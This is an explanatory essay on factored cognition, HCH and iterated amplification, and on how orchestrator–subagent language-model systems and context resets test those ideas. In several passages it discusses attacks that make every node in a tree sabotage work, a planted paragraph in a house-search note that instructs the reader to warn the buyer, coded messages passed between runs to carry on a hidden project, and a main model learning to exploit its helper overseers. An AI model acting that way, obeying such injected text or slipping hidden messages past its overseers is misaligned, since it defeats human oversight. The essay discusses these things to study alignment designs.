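# Orchestrator–subagent systems as tests of factored cognition

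## Factored cognition, amplification and delegation between model instances

Factored cognition is the idea that people or machines can do difficult thinking by splitting it into many small pieces and giving each to a worker who never sees the whole. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran a project under that name from 2018. It was interested in the idea because several proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, rely on it. A person who cannot judge a whole economic policy or the security of a large computer network may still be able to judge the parts, and an AI system could learn from those judgments.

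Companies now run systems that work in a similar way. One instance of a language model, the orchestrator, divides a task among other instances, called subagents, which report back to it. Developers built these systems to get better answers to hard requests, not to test an alignment proposal, but the systems still provide evidence about how far thinking can be divided. For years, researchers could explore that question only through thought experiments or trials with volunteers.

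### The hypothesis and the ten-minute worker

People have long divided labour. In an example from *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020), some people build an electric car's engine and battery, others design the steering, and others test for safety. A person doing one of the smallest jobs may know little about how it fits with the rest, but everyone knows that they are making a car. The factored cognition hypothesis makes a stronger claim about cognitive tasks, meaning tasks whose product is information or an answer (solving a mathematics problem, analysing a dataset, summarising a story). It holds that workers can solve complex ones through "recursive decomposition into self-contained, interpretable sub-tasks".

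The difficult requirement is that each subtask be "self-contained", meaning that a worker can solve it without knowing the larger task it serves. For example, a worker solving part of a hard physics problem need not have seen the whole problem or even know that it is about physics. "Recursive" means that a worker can split a subtask that is too big and pass the pieces on.

Each worker also has very little time. In the relay experiment that Goldhaber and Evans report, programmers had ten minutes each before handing over to the next person; other documents from Ought give the worker fifteen. Ten minutes may be only just enough to read a complicated problem, so to contribute anything, a worker needs a piece that makes sense by itself. A commenter on the relay post gave a practical reason for such short shifts. Researchers who want to train a model to imitate people can collect many samples of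 ten minutes' work, but hardly any of ten years' work.

Goldhaber and Evans call their wording loose, and it does leave open how many tasks must be divisible in this way, how much extra work the division may add, and whose performance the workers must match. Much of the disagreement about the evidence comes from different answers to these questions.

### Iteration, recursion and HCH

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives a compact notation for the ways in which short-lived workers can combine. Let H be a human worker with fifteen minutes, and let x be a task. Then f(x, n) is a procedure that produces a solution to x while calling on H at most n times. In the simplest case one person gets the task and returns whatever they manage in one sitting:

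f(x, n) = H(x)

Iteration uses several workers in a row. With three calls it looks like this:

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The innermost call in the formula runs first. Its worker gets the task, an empty state and the information that two calls remain, and leaves notes. The next worker gets the task and those notes, and the last one finishes. Every worker sees the whole task, so iteration alone does not require self-contained subtasks. But each worker must be able to read the notes, add something useful and write it down before time runs out.

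Recursion lets a worker put questions to further workers, who may do the same, up to a total of n calls:

f(x, n) = H(x, H_limit n)

Ought illustrates factored cognition with the multiplication 351 × 5019. The top worker asks one worker for 300 × 5019 and another for 50 × 5019. They return 1,505,700 and 250,950. The top worker then asks for the sum of these and 5019, and returns 1,761,669. The worker who computes 50 × 5019 does not need to know the original problem. To keep the total number of calls finite, each worker has a budget, decides how much of it each subquestion may use, and gets back whatever is unused.

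Removing the limit on n gives HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". This is an idealised tree in which a person answers a question with the help of other people, each of whom has the same kind of help, without end. Nobody can run HCH, but it describes what a question-answering system would do if it could draw on unlimited careful human thought, all of it in small portions.

On its *Factored Cognition* project page, Ought asks the reader to imagine working for fifteen minutes with 100 fast assistants, each an exact copy of the reader and also limited to fifteen minutes. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. If each assistant has 100 assistants, and each of those has 100 more, the lowest level holds a million copies. The project set out to answer questions such as whether a million people with fifteen minutes each could explain a branch of physics that none of them has studied.

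Ought points out that recursion or iteration, together with pointers (references that let a worker pass on a large document without reading it), can carry out any computation, because each worker need only perform a single step of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. This shows that a tree of workers could execute any program it was given. It does not settle the hypothesis, which also requires the workers to find the program during their short shifts.

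### Amplification and distillation

A tree of a million people is too expensive to use even once. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to approximate its answers with a single model. Amplify^H(X) denotes the combined system of H and several copies of X, where H is now a human expert and X is the model in its current state. In the amplification step, the expert is given a question Q and thinks of a helpful subquestion Q₁. A copy of X returns an answer A₁, which the expert uses to choose the next subquestion, and after k rounds the expert writes the final answer A. In the distillation step, the researchers train X on the pair (Q, A) so that it learns to produce A from Q directly, without subquestions. The improved X then assists the expert in the next cycle.

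Training can start even though X at first answers at random, because the expert, H, can ignore its answers. At that stage Amplify^H(X) is simply H, and X learns to answer the questions that H can answer unaided. Once X answers those reliably, H can use its help to answer slightly larger ones. To reduce the expert's workload, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model, H′, to imitate how the expert chooses subquestions and combines the answers, and H′ does most of the coordinating.

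In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) the example is the defence of a computer network. A person cannot watch every machine, but can say whether one line in a log file looks suspicious, and can also split the large job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways in which the two might interact. With one intermediate question added, the cycle runs like this:

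```
H alone                        Is this log line suspicious?    -> X learns to answer directly
H + X (on single log lines)    Is this server under attack?    -> X learns to answer directly
H + X (on servers, routers)    Is the network under attack?    -> X learns to answer directly
```

Each row uses what X learned in the row above. If H asks ten subquestions every time, then three rounds after X has learned H's unaided answers, one call to X approximates a tree with a thousand workers at its lowest level. This call takes no more compute than any other call to X.

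Christiano and colleagues say that training discards the decomposition tree, and they expect the finished model to reach its answers another way, perhaps by treating the problem as a whole. They consider this an advantage, because solving a problem in independent pieces can be far less efficient than considering it all at once. They also require only a small improvement from the decomposition. If ten copies of the model X working together do ten per cent better than one, X has something to learn from. The method then needs that gain to survive distillation and the next round to bring another.

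### One question, two systems

An orchestrator with subagents carries out the amplification step while answering the user, and need not involve distillation. A model also takes over the expert's part. Christiano and colleagues had allowed for this, expecting that the expert, H, might delegate even the search for useful subquestions to the model being trained, X, once X became good enough. To see what the newer systems share with the older idea, we can follow one of their example questions through both: which of two designs for a city's public transit system is better?

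In an HCH tree, the person at the top has only minutes, too little time to read two long design documents. They ask which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The worker who gets the question about usefulness splits it into questions about which groups of riders each design serves badly, how capacity compares with likely use, and how long people will wait. The worker on costs separates construction from maintenance. A worker further down is asked to find comparable projects and what they cost, and can do this without knowing that anyone is choosing between two designs. Each worker then combines the answers they asked for and passes the result up. The person at the top may find that one design is cheaper and the other reaches more people, and has to decide how much the wider reach is worth. In the amplification scheme, human values enter at this step,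 because the scheme has no outside measure of a good answer and relies on how the person puts the pieces together.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the other route, for a research feature built on the company's Claude models. The orchestrator reads the user's question, makes a plan and saves it outside its context window, the limited amount of text a model instance can take into account at once, because the system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens (units of text somewhat shorter than a word). It then writes each subagent a brief, which should state an objective, the form of the report, which tools and sources to use, and where the subtask ends. Anthropic's rule of thumb for a direct comparison is two to four subagents with ten to fifteen tool calls each, so the transit question might go to one subagent for ridership, one for costs and one for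 risks.

Each subagent starts with a fresh context and works from its brief. It searches, evaluates the results, searches again to fill any gaps, and returns a condensed report. The orchestrator waits for the reports and combines them. If the cost figures for the two designs rest on different assumptions, it can send out another subagent. When it has enough information, it writes the answer, and a separate instance adds citations to the claims.

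The orchestrator's brief has the same role as the self-contained question in HCH, and both can fail by leaving out context the recipient needs. Anthropic's early orchestrators gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the 2021 automotive chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The subagents had not seen the plan that would have made the instruction clear.

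The two routes still differ greatly. HCH has unlimited depth and each worker does very little, whereas Anthropic describes a single layer of subagents that each do a substantial piece of research. The orchestrator also sees the user's whole request and keeps its own context while it waits. Ought had considered letting human workers keep their context in this way, but disliked the idea because stopping the clock while a worker waits for an answer in effect gives the worker more time to think, so the short shift is no longer a constraint. Ought preferred to have a new person take over after each subquestion, working only from what the previous one had written down.

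The design also allows a brief to describe the whole project, which will often help. But a subagent that knows the larger task is more like the engineer in the car factory than the worker who has never heard of the physics problem. A good result from such a system therefore supports a weaker claim than the factored cognition hypothesis, namely that capable workers can share out a job under a coordinator who sees all of it.

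### The capability claim and the alignment claim

People who discuss these systems often conflate two claims that need separate evidence. The capability claim is that divided work can match undivided work. The alignment claim is that a divided system stays as trustworthy as its parts. In the comments on Goldhaber and Evans's post, the reader who explained the ten-minute shifts made the same distinction and treated the factored cognition hypothesis as a capability claim. A safe divided system would be of little use if it could not compete because, as the reader said, developers would then have strong incentives to build AI some other way, and the result might not be aligned.

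The capability claim has a weaker and a stronger version. The training scheme of Christiano and colleagues requires only the weaker one, that several coordinated copies outperform a single copy. A developer who wants to replace a single long-running agent with a tree of small workers needs the stronger one, that the tree matches the agent's performance at an acceptable cost. An experiment can easily support the weaker version and provide evidence against the stronger one.

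The alignment claim depends on what "trustworthy" means, and participants in the same discussion disagreed somewhat about this. The reader took the starting unit to be weak but aligned. Another participant replied that the hope was for a cheap and honest unit, meaning roughly that all its computation goes into answering the question it received and that its messages are in plain English where an operator can read them. This requirement is narrower and easier to check. One comment compared such a system to a bureaucracy in which all the staff do their jobs, so that anyone who follows the official paperwork knows what is going on. It also warned that training does not produce such staff by default, since departments learn to tell the boss what the boss wants to hear.

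Even if every node is honest in this sense, the tree as a whole may not be. Ought itself worried that each worker could act sensibly on what they see, with no step that looks like a mistake, and the whole could still go wrong because nobody has the full picture. In the transit example, every subanswer about cost and speed could be accurate while no one had asked about passengers who cannot climb stairs. OpenAI's network example suggests a more troubling problem. "Consider attacks on the servers" is a reasonable subtask whether the goal is to defend a network or break into it. The more self-contained the designers make that subtask, the less the worker can tell which goal it serves.

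*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critical essay on the scheme, separates the assumption that amplification robustly preserves alignment from the assumption that at least some human experts can keep amplifying until they reach arbitrarily high capability. The essay aims its criticism at amplification and raises no real objection to distillation, whose success it treats as mostly a matter for experiment.

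Benchmarks cannot show whether the alignment proposals would work, because those proposals are meant for tasks where no person can tell whether the final answer is good. A benchmark scores final answers that somebody can check, and high scores would be expected both from honest subagents and from subagents that behave well only when their answers are easy to verify.

It also matters whether the tree still exists when the system runs. *Factored Cognition*, a 2022 tutorial chapter from Ought, contrasts process-based systems, in which people supervise the individual steps of reasoning, with outcome-based systems, which developers optimise only for the final result. A running orchestrator leaves briefs and reports that people can read, which provide at least some of the material for supervising the process. A distilled model leaves no such record, so trust in it has to come from the quality of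 the answers it learned from and some assurance that it learned to give such answers for the right reasons.

### Why people stood in for models

When researchers first wanted to test these ideas, no model could take a worker's place on an open-ended question. Christiano and colleagues tried their training cycle on small algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written program as the expert, and said that the results did not show whether humans can break down interesting real tasks. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argued more generally for experiments with people on alignment questions, especially for tasks that machine learning could not yet handle. Ought's project was one of its precedents.

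People had two roles in this work. As H, they were the intended participants, because the plan was to record how people think in small explicit steps and train a model to do the same. As X, they stood in for models that did not yet exist. Ought's 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* makes this substitution explicit. It assumes that an expert cares only about the score their answers receive. That score can be money for a human expert or the reward signal for a model trained by reinforcement learning, so an experimenter can study the same delegation problem with either.

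Using people in place of models is an imperfect test and can bias the results against the hypothesis. A model can start from exactly the same state repeatedly but a person cannot, so Ought proposed using a different human each time and relying on the written workspace to bring them all to roughly the same point. Christiano and colleagues also expected copies of a model to be easier to coordinate than a team of people, because the copies have no office politics or conflicting preferences to manage and can work one after another on tasks that do not split into parallel parts. If a group of people fails at a divided task, that therefore does not show that models would fail at it.

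Volunteers could provide hardly any evidence about the alignment claim, because the programmers in the relay had no reason to mislead one another, while a trained model might acquire one. Ought's later work with paid experts addressed this difficulty by asking how to reward people with untrusted motives so that they help as much as someone who wants to help, even when the question is too hard for the person paying to tell good work from bad.

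## Many strong copies or many weak overseers

Researchers use the word amplification for two designs that use nodes, the individual workers in the tree, very differently. In the first, a capable orchestrator gives a few copies about as capable as itself large pieces of work, each of which may take a skilled person hours. In the second, a deep tree of deliberately limited nodes does the work, or judges work done by a stronger system. Designers choose strong copies to get more done, and they accept the lower ability of weak overseers because a limited node's behavior is easier to test.

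### What a node may see

These designs correspond to high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight in the discussion of iterated amplification. The overseer is the person, or the model imitating a person, who divides a question and combines the answers. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day, reads as much of the input as time allows, and can look at whatever a delegated subtask returns. The main requirement is that they try to be helpful.

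A low-bandwidth overseer can only receive inputs from a fixed, finite set. This limit applies to the original question as well as the answers to subquestions. If something is too large, the overseer can only pass on a pointer to it.

The set of inputs is very small. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano proposes testing how many different queries a careful person could face before one made them behave badly. He felt "pretty safe" with 10⁸ queries and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰, and did not know where between them the bad behavior would start. A set of 10⁸ inputs can hold every two-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, or every string of five lower-case letters. A set of 10³⁰ can hold every seven-word phrase from the same vocabulary. Ordinary English is more predictable than arbitrary strings, so the limits for normal text are very roughly ten words with 10⁸ inputs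 and just under forty with 10³⁰.

A low-bandwidth overseer can receive so few different inputs that the designers could record in advance what a person would do with each one and replace the person with a lookup table. So anyone who doubts that a huge number of table lookups could carry out some task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

### Why a narrow input was meant to be safer

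Christiano wants each node to be corrigible, which here means that it cooperates with whoever is asking by being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. A node can stop cooperating by chance. If that happens on one day in a million, a group of several nodes can probably reduce the rate to one in a billion, because two members will rarely fail together. Christiano calls this reliability amplification.

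Using more copies does not help against an input that makes every copy misbehave. If a clever argument persuades one copy to sabotage the work, it will persuade the others too. Christiano calls such an input an attack. It might also be a threat or something that exploits a quirk of human perception, and a copy that has fallen for it may pass it on to others. Security amplification is the attempt to combine corrigible nodes into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

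Christiano bases the argument on a measure of query complexity. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on a single node, and k₀ the complexity of the simplest questions, which nobody can divide further. If k₀ is below k_A, the group can break any query as complex as an attack into harmless pieces before a node reads it. The simplest attack on the group must then be more complex than the simplest attack on one member. Building a group out of such groups increases the complexity of the simplest attack again.

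To define complexity, Christiano imagines a well-meaning person who picks queries at random in various ways. Half the time this person picks a random larger question and then one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability of ending up with query Q, the complexity of Q is k(Q) = −log µ(Q), so rare queries count as complex. A subquestion Q′ collects probability from every larger question Qᵢ that could have led to it:

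µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N

The subquestion "when did this happen?" might come from an inquiry into the causes of the Great Depression or from one into the consequences of the Spanish flu. A subquestion is simpler than its parent question as long as no single possible parent has more than 1/(2N) of the total probability, where N is the number of subquestions that each larger question produces and the 2 comes from "half the time". With sixteen subquestions, each must discard about five bits of information about where it came from. By this measure, a subtask that reveals little about the larger task is safer to read, so making subtasks self-contained is more than a convenience.

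Christiano expects a better definition to replace this one. The figure of 10⁸ is based on a practical estimate of how many queries a team could search. A person who invents a query every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. If they look for attacks on purpose, they might find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would. The team could therefore search a space of a hundred million queries fairly thoroughly.

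It is much less certain that the division protects the group. Christiano later concluded that meta-execution, his procedure for answering a query without any node reading it whole, cannot achieve security amplification on its own, though he still thought the basic approach plausible. Another objection comes from computer security. A system flexible enough to answer general questions can probably run arbitrary programs, including harmful ones that arrive in pieces that look harmless. Nodes that see only the pieces may be less able to recognise such a program than one node that sees all of it, so the system could become less secure even as each node becomes more secure.

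A group of corrigible nodes is also not necessarily corrigible. One node might ask what the user wants and get back a description of the user's values. Another might then ask which action is best according to that description. Each question seems harmless, but together they produce an action optimised for an approximate description of the user's values, and the user no longer has a chance to correct it. Christiano concludes that the people in the tree need to be sensible and also to understand which kinds of optimisation cause this problem. He regards that as an open theoretical question.

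### One house search, three trees

Suppose a buyer is choosing among 64 neighbourhoods, eight in each of eight cities. Every neighbourhood has sixteen notes of a hundred words each, on schools, noise, prices and so on. That makes 1,024 notes and 102,400 words.

With strong copies, the orchestrator starts one subagent for each city. Each subagent reads 12,800 words, considers how the features affect one another, and writes a 300-word report. The orchestrator then reads the reports, which total 2,400 words, and recommends a neighbourhood.

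A tree of limited nodes might assign one node to each note and have it return a mark from one to five. Another 64 nodes each turn one neighbourhood's sixteen marks into a fifty-word summary. The neighbourhoods then go through a six-round knockout tournament, in which 63 nodes each read two summaries and pick the better neighbourhood.

Under Christiano's stricter limit of 10⁸ inputs, even a hundred-word note is too long for one node, so ten nodes each read ten words and return a mark, and an eleventh combines the marks. Sixteen marks are also too many for one node, so each neighbourhood needs two nodes to take eight marks each and a third to merge their results. The tournament compares single marks and settles ties at random.

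| | Strong copies | Limited nodes | Limited nodes, at most 10⁸ inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 9 | 1,151 | 11,519 |
| Levels | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Most text any node reads | 12,800 words | about 100 words | about 10 words |

The last column is generous, because it leaves out the words of the question itself.

Suppose a seller has slipped a paragraph into one note, claiming that every other neighbourhood is about to flood and telling whoever reads it to warn the buyer. A strong subagent reads the whole paragraph and, if it believes the claim, can repeat it in its report to the orchestrator. In either narrow tree, a node that reads the paragraph can pass on only a mark, so the seller can distort at most one mark in sixteen for one neighbourhood.

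That protection comes from restricting the answers as well as the questions. If people in a tree can reply in free text, someone far down may ignore their task and instead argue that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the argument is persuasive, the next person passes it on. A very large tree will produce many such messages, and the most persuasive will reach the top, whether or not they are true. A critic of HCH raised this problem and stressed that it arises even if everyone in the tree means well.

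### What the narrowing costs

The strict tree can also lose meaning when it splits a text between nodes. Suppose a note begins "The primary school has the best results in the city" and continues "but the council will close it at the end of June". The first node receives only the first ten words and rates the school five out of five. The second receives the rest, which doesn't identify what will close. More nodes could work out what "it" refers to, but someone would have to write explicit instructions for a step that readers take without noticing.

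Some abilities may be lost entirely when a task is divided this way. A bilingual person can translate a sentence but usually cannot explain how, so they cannot teach the method to people who each see only two words. Christiano proposes to keep dividing anyway and accept worse translations. After enough rounds, the system may not know French and can only suggest looking things up in a dictionary. He calls the remaining node an "impoverished overseer", which can respond only to the billion most common queries.

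Such an overseer could still ask for help, for example from a human translator. Christiano thinks this may make up for the lost knowledge if the system learns when to rely on outside sources, but it would then have to weigh each source's benefit against the risk of being misled. He most needs the impoverished overseer to be universal, meaning that enough copies of it can become arbitrarily capable except for the particular knowledge they lack. A small set of simple questions and answers would then be enough of a core for all further reasoning. If amplification works well, he gives about even odds that it will use a core that people explicitly understand rather than a messy one learned from humans.

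A little evidence suggests that narrow nodes can do more than one might expect. Christiano reported playing three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what an image shows and the judge may look at only one pixel. One debater says that it is a cat because it has pointed ears, then that two lines meet at about sixty degrees, and so on down to a single pixel. Christiano thought that the honest debater could win quite easily, and took this as a strong sign that amplification could classify images. However, three rounds are very few, and the debaters could choose a useful chain of claims because they had seen the whole picture and already knew the answer. A tree made up only of one-pixel judges would have to find the chain itself.

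The narrowing also weakens one of the original reasons for optimism about the scheme. A system that imitates people might inherit their common sense, including much that they could not put into words. If no node may use this unspoken knowledge, people must work out how to reason explicitly before an AI can learn from them. This is a harder research problem, and closer to the symbolic AI of earlier decades.

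### How big a model node is

Products such as Anthropic's research feature test the first design. Their subagents run long loops of searching and reading, and the designers have not limited them to inputs that a team could check in advance. The gap between these subagents and the ten-minute worker has also grown quickly.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the gap in human working time. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done while being timed. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put GPT-4, from 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026)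 put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at sixteen hours (96 ten-minute shifts) or more, though METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than sixteen hours.

These figures are for success half the time, and a tree usually needs better odds from its nodes. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* discusses an earlier METR result in which a model's horizon was one hour at 50 per cent success but only about fifteen minutes at 80 per cent. A simple extrapolation put it below one minute at 99 per cent. Those numbers fit a short formula, where h is the 50 per cent horizon and t is the length of the task:

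P(success) = h / (h + t)

A model with a sixteen-hour horizon that followed the same curve would succeed at four-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time, but would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of just under ten minutes. This illustration is rough, because METR considers estimates at such high success rates unreliable for lack of data, and newer models may follow a different curve. But it suggests that the sixteen-hour node and the ten-minute worker may be the same model, depending on how often its answer has to be right.

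The effect occurs in both kinds of tree. If eight subagents each take a four-hour piece, succeed 80 per cent of the time and fail independently, all eight succeed only about 17 per cent of the time, unless the orchestrator notices failures and replaces the subagents that fail. In the house search with 1,151 limited nodes, a success rate of 99 per cent still means about a dozen wrong answers. A wrong score for street noise hardly matters, but a mistake in the final comparison decides the result.

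Epoch AI also points out that a model can fail at tasks shorter than its time horizon. A model that finishes a day's programming may still fail at something a person does in five minutes. METR's figures therefore show that model nodes can do far more than the ten-minute worker on certain kinds of task, which is enough to change how an experiment with them should be interpreted.

### What a successful fan-out confirms

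A group can always match its best member by giving that member the whole job. In a debate about whether companies prove that problems can be divided, one participant gave the example of a hundred people with a month to work, who can do whatever one of them could do alone in that time. The interesting question is whether the group can succeed when nobody does a large share of the work.

The same applies to subagents. If an orchestrator gives a programming project to five copies and one of them writes nearly all the code that matters, the success shows that the model can program. To count as evidence for the factored cognition hypothesis, an experiment would have to report the largest piece of work that any node did and show that the results hold up as that piece gets smaller. Product evaluations typically report only the whole system's score. Whether several agents beat one agent given the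 same amount of compute is a separate question.

If capable overseers with hours of time and plenty of text cannot divide a task, overseers limited to ten words will not manage it either. A well-run fan-out that fails is therefore evidence against both designs, while one that succeeds directly supports only the use of strong copies. Success also gives the weak-overseer design some indirect support, because each subagent's piece might divide into smaller ones. The factored cognition hypothesis is about how far that division can continue, and a system with a single layer of subagents tests only the first step.

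A fan-out to subagents may also fail because the orchestrator wrote vague briefs for a task that a better orchestrator could have divided. A negative result therefore counts against the design only if the developers made a serious attempt at the delegation or trained the model for it.

### Unequal nodes

Many systems fit neither design exactly because their nodes differ in strength. Anthropic's research feature originally used Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 for the subagents. This is a sensible way to save money, since a bad search spoils only one part of the work, whereas a bad plan spoils every part. The subagents were not weak overseers, because Sonnet 4 could read long documents and act on what it found, and Opus 4, the stronger model, still decided the answer.

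Putting the weaker node in charge is closer to what the alignment proposals need. The training scheme of Christiano and colleagues reaches this arrangement gradually. If it succeeds, the assistants eventually know more than the expert they assist, but the expert still has the final say.

Ought tried a version of this with people in 2019, when it moved from experiments that divide a task to experiments that divide the evaluation of expert work (Ought, 2019). Each judge could read only 650 characters, around a hundred words. More than sixty participants were spending over 150 hours a week on these experiments. In this design, the tree evaluates an answer instead of producing it. A judge who could not write a good essay on a subject may still be able to check whether one quotation supports one claim.

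The judges were weaker than the experts, but not weak in Christiano's stricter sense. If ten words of ordinary English allow about 10⁸ possible inputs, a hundred words allow about 10⁸⁰, far too many to search for attacks. Ought's limit mainly tested whether people can evaluate in small pieces. It could not show that the judges were safe from a highly skilled deceiver.

That matters more when the stronger party is a trained model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, argues that most alignment proposals rely on helper models to train or check a main model, and that they will fail if the main model learns to exploit the helpers. It rates proposals on the main model's ability to exploit a helper and its incentive to do so. Learning from a model of human preferences is rated medium for ability and high for incentive, as are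 debate and other methods for supervising models stronger than their supervisors. Plain imitation is also rated medium for ability, but low for incentive, because the model gains nothing by producing an answer that a person would not have given.

The ability rating rises to high for the version of amplification that trains by imitation. This goes against the idea that a helper is trustworthy because it is simple. A small model may have no plans of its own and still approve bad work if a stronger model has learned what it approves. Christiano's limit was meant to address this by leaving so few possible inputs that people could search for the bad ones first. A small language model that reads whole reports is cheaper than a large one, but it has too many possible inputs for such a search.

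### Was the ten-minute limit ever the point?

One reply to the comparison with ten-minute workers is that the time limit was only meant to make training data easier to collect. If so, a model that can work for sixteen hours doesn't need the limit, and its longer working time should not count against it.

In a thought experiment from discussions of factored cognition, a model answers any question as a person would after thinking for t minutes, and the operator chooses t. The question is whether one run of a thousand days is more dangerous than a long chain of ten-minute runs. One participant answered that the time limit mainly saves money and that the protection comes from the honesty requirement, which rules out hidden messages in an answer. If each run can pass coded notes to the next, the chain can carry on a long hidden project however short the runs are.

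The same participant did see one reason to distrust the long run, which was that a person who has thought about something for years may reason in ways that never come up in ten minutes. A model trained on short samples would have to guess at that later reasoning, because long thought may not repeat the steps of short thought the way long multiplication repeats those of short multiplication. The questioner replied that ten-minute samples would be only a tiny part of such a model's training data, and that most of it would be existing text, including research papers that took a year to produce. Developers have since built language models largely in that way, so the original reason for collecting ten-minute samples is now much weaker.

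The reply is therefore mostly right about time, but it does not remove the need to limit what a node may read, which had a separate purpose. An overseer's bandwidth depends on how much they read, however long they spend, so one who thinks about ten words for a whole day is still low-bandwidth. Security amplification depends on the number of different inputs a node might receive. A research subagent may read tens of thousands of words, many from web pages written by strangers, and no team could test more than a tiny fraction of what it might encounter. Christiano thought that a high-bandwidth system might still be made secure by training the final distilled model to behave acceptably even on its worst inputs. An orchestrator that delegates while it answers the user, with no distillation afterwards, would need that robustness in every subagent it starts.

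## Passing unfinished work from one worker to the next

A worker who runs out of time can pass an unfinished task to someone else. Goldhaber and Evans tried this between September and November 2018 in their relay experiment, where 103 volunteer programmers had ten minutes each.

The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that take some insight and a working program. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player saw only the problem, and spent ten minutes writing notes in a shared Google document and code in a shared editor. Then a second player, who had seen none of this work, took over the document and the editor. A chain of players ended when someone computed an answer the website accepted.

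### Four problems out of forty

The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, or 288 ten-minute shifts, which is about seven per problem. Fifteen problems got five players or fewer. Goldhaber and Evans expected a player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so some of those 15 attempts may have ended before a solo programmer would have finished.

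The four successful chains took 30, 40, 70 and 100 minutes, against estimates of 27, 24, 30 and 60 minutes for one person. In total, the relay took about 1.7 times as long. This ratio makes the relay look better than it was, because it leaves out the 44 hours spent on problems nobody solved. However, the website accepts only exact answers, and at least one failure was off by only 0.00000001, after thirteen attempts at a problem called A Scoop of Blancmange.

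The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. They had to count the numbers below 10⁴⁰ that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. Their program used true-or-false flags to record which digits had already appeared in a number, but one line wrongly set the first digit's flag to false. A program with this mistake rejects 9876543210, because it treats the 9 as missing. The mistake was still there when the last player stopped. Goldhaber and Evans think that it probably contributed to the failure, and that the size of the problem made it hard for anyone to find the bug in ten minutes.

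They conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient at such problems in a relay than alone. They made no rigorous comparison, and players might have got better at dividing the work with practice. Goldhaber later added that the choice of problems, the teams or the software could explain the result, and that he could not conclude much about factored cognition from it.

### What the next player needed

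One player recalled that shifts varied a lot. Some problems came with a ten-page document that listed everything anyone had tried but gave no clear next step, and a few times reading it took the whole ten minutes. The best shifts began with a well-defined task. For example, one problem needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Finding a bug, by contrast, often required understanding both the problem and the code.

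Players began marking up their notes, for example with square brackets and strikethrough, to show their successors what to skip. On one problem, players spent several shifts tidying the document and writing out next steps. A reader of the experiment suggested that one player in every few should do only this, and a player replied that people had come up with the same plan during the game and written it into at least one document.

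The primality test was a self-contained subtask that arose inside a chain, though the rules didn't require players to create subtasks like this. Every player could read the whole problem and all the notes, so the relay tested iteration. It could not show whether people can solve a problem in a tree where each person sees only one question. Ought used different software, called Mosaic, for experiments of that kind in 2019. Goldhaber and Evans wrote that their own set-up would matter less if the tree turned out to be the important case.

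### Agents that restart with an empty context

A language-model agent on a long programming job has a similar problem, because the project soon produces more text than fits in its context window. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

Developers have two main ways around this. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes compaction, in which the model summarises its conversation when the window is nearly full and continues from the summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the agent also keeps the five files it opened most recently. The second method, a context reset, is much closer to the relay than compaction is, because it starts a new session with an empty window and the agent has to learn the state of the work from files.

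Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents*, from November 2025, sets up such a chain. A harness is the software that starts a model's sessions and connects it to tools. The first session, the initializer, prepares the project. Each later session makes some progress and leaves a structured update in a progress file, which is kept alongside the history of changes in the version-control program Git. According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference for developers, the initializer also leaves a script that sets up the project and a list of features, with flags for the ones that pass their tests.

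If the relay is a good guide, sessions in such a chain will probably spend much of their time catching up, be misled by outdated or mistaken notes, and leave bugs unfixed when no single session has time to understand the whole program. However, the people in the relay struggled mainly because they read slowly and had a ten-minute limit, while a model can read a long document in seconds.

### The cost of catching up

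KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured what it costs one agent to take over another's unfinished work. They gave a Qwen model 75 real software problems that take a programmer between fifteen minutes and four hours, and interrupted it at fixed points, such as after its first edit or its first test result. This produced 181 half-finished jobs. A fresh agent then took over each job four times, always with the same files but with different information about what had happened before. These are the results when the successor was the same Qwen model:

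| What the successor received | Median number of events | Median prompt tokens | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 | 1.63 million | 46.4% |
| Files and full log | 41 | 811,000 | 52.5% |
| Files and a free-form summary | 53 | 602,000 | 51.4% |
| Files and structured notes | 55 | 660,000 | 50.8% |

An event is an action by the agent or the result of that action. The prompt token count covers all the text the model processes over the run, including text it processes again at each turn.

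Models, too, have to do extra work to catch up. A successor with only the files had to work out why the code had changed and rerun tests, which took about twice as many events. The extra work was greatest when the first agent had just edited the code in response to a failed test, because the files do not show what failed or why the agent made its last edit.

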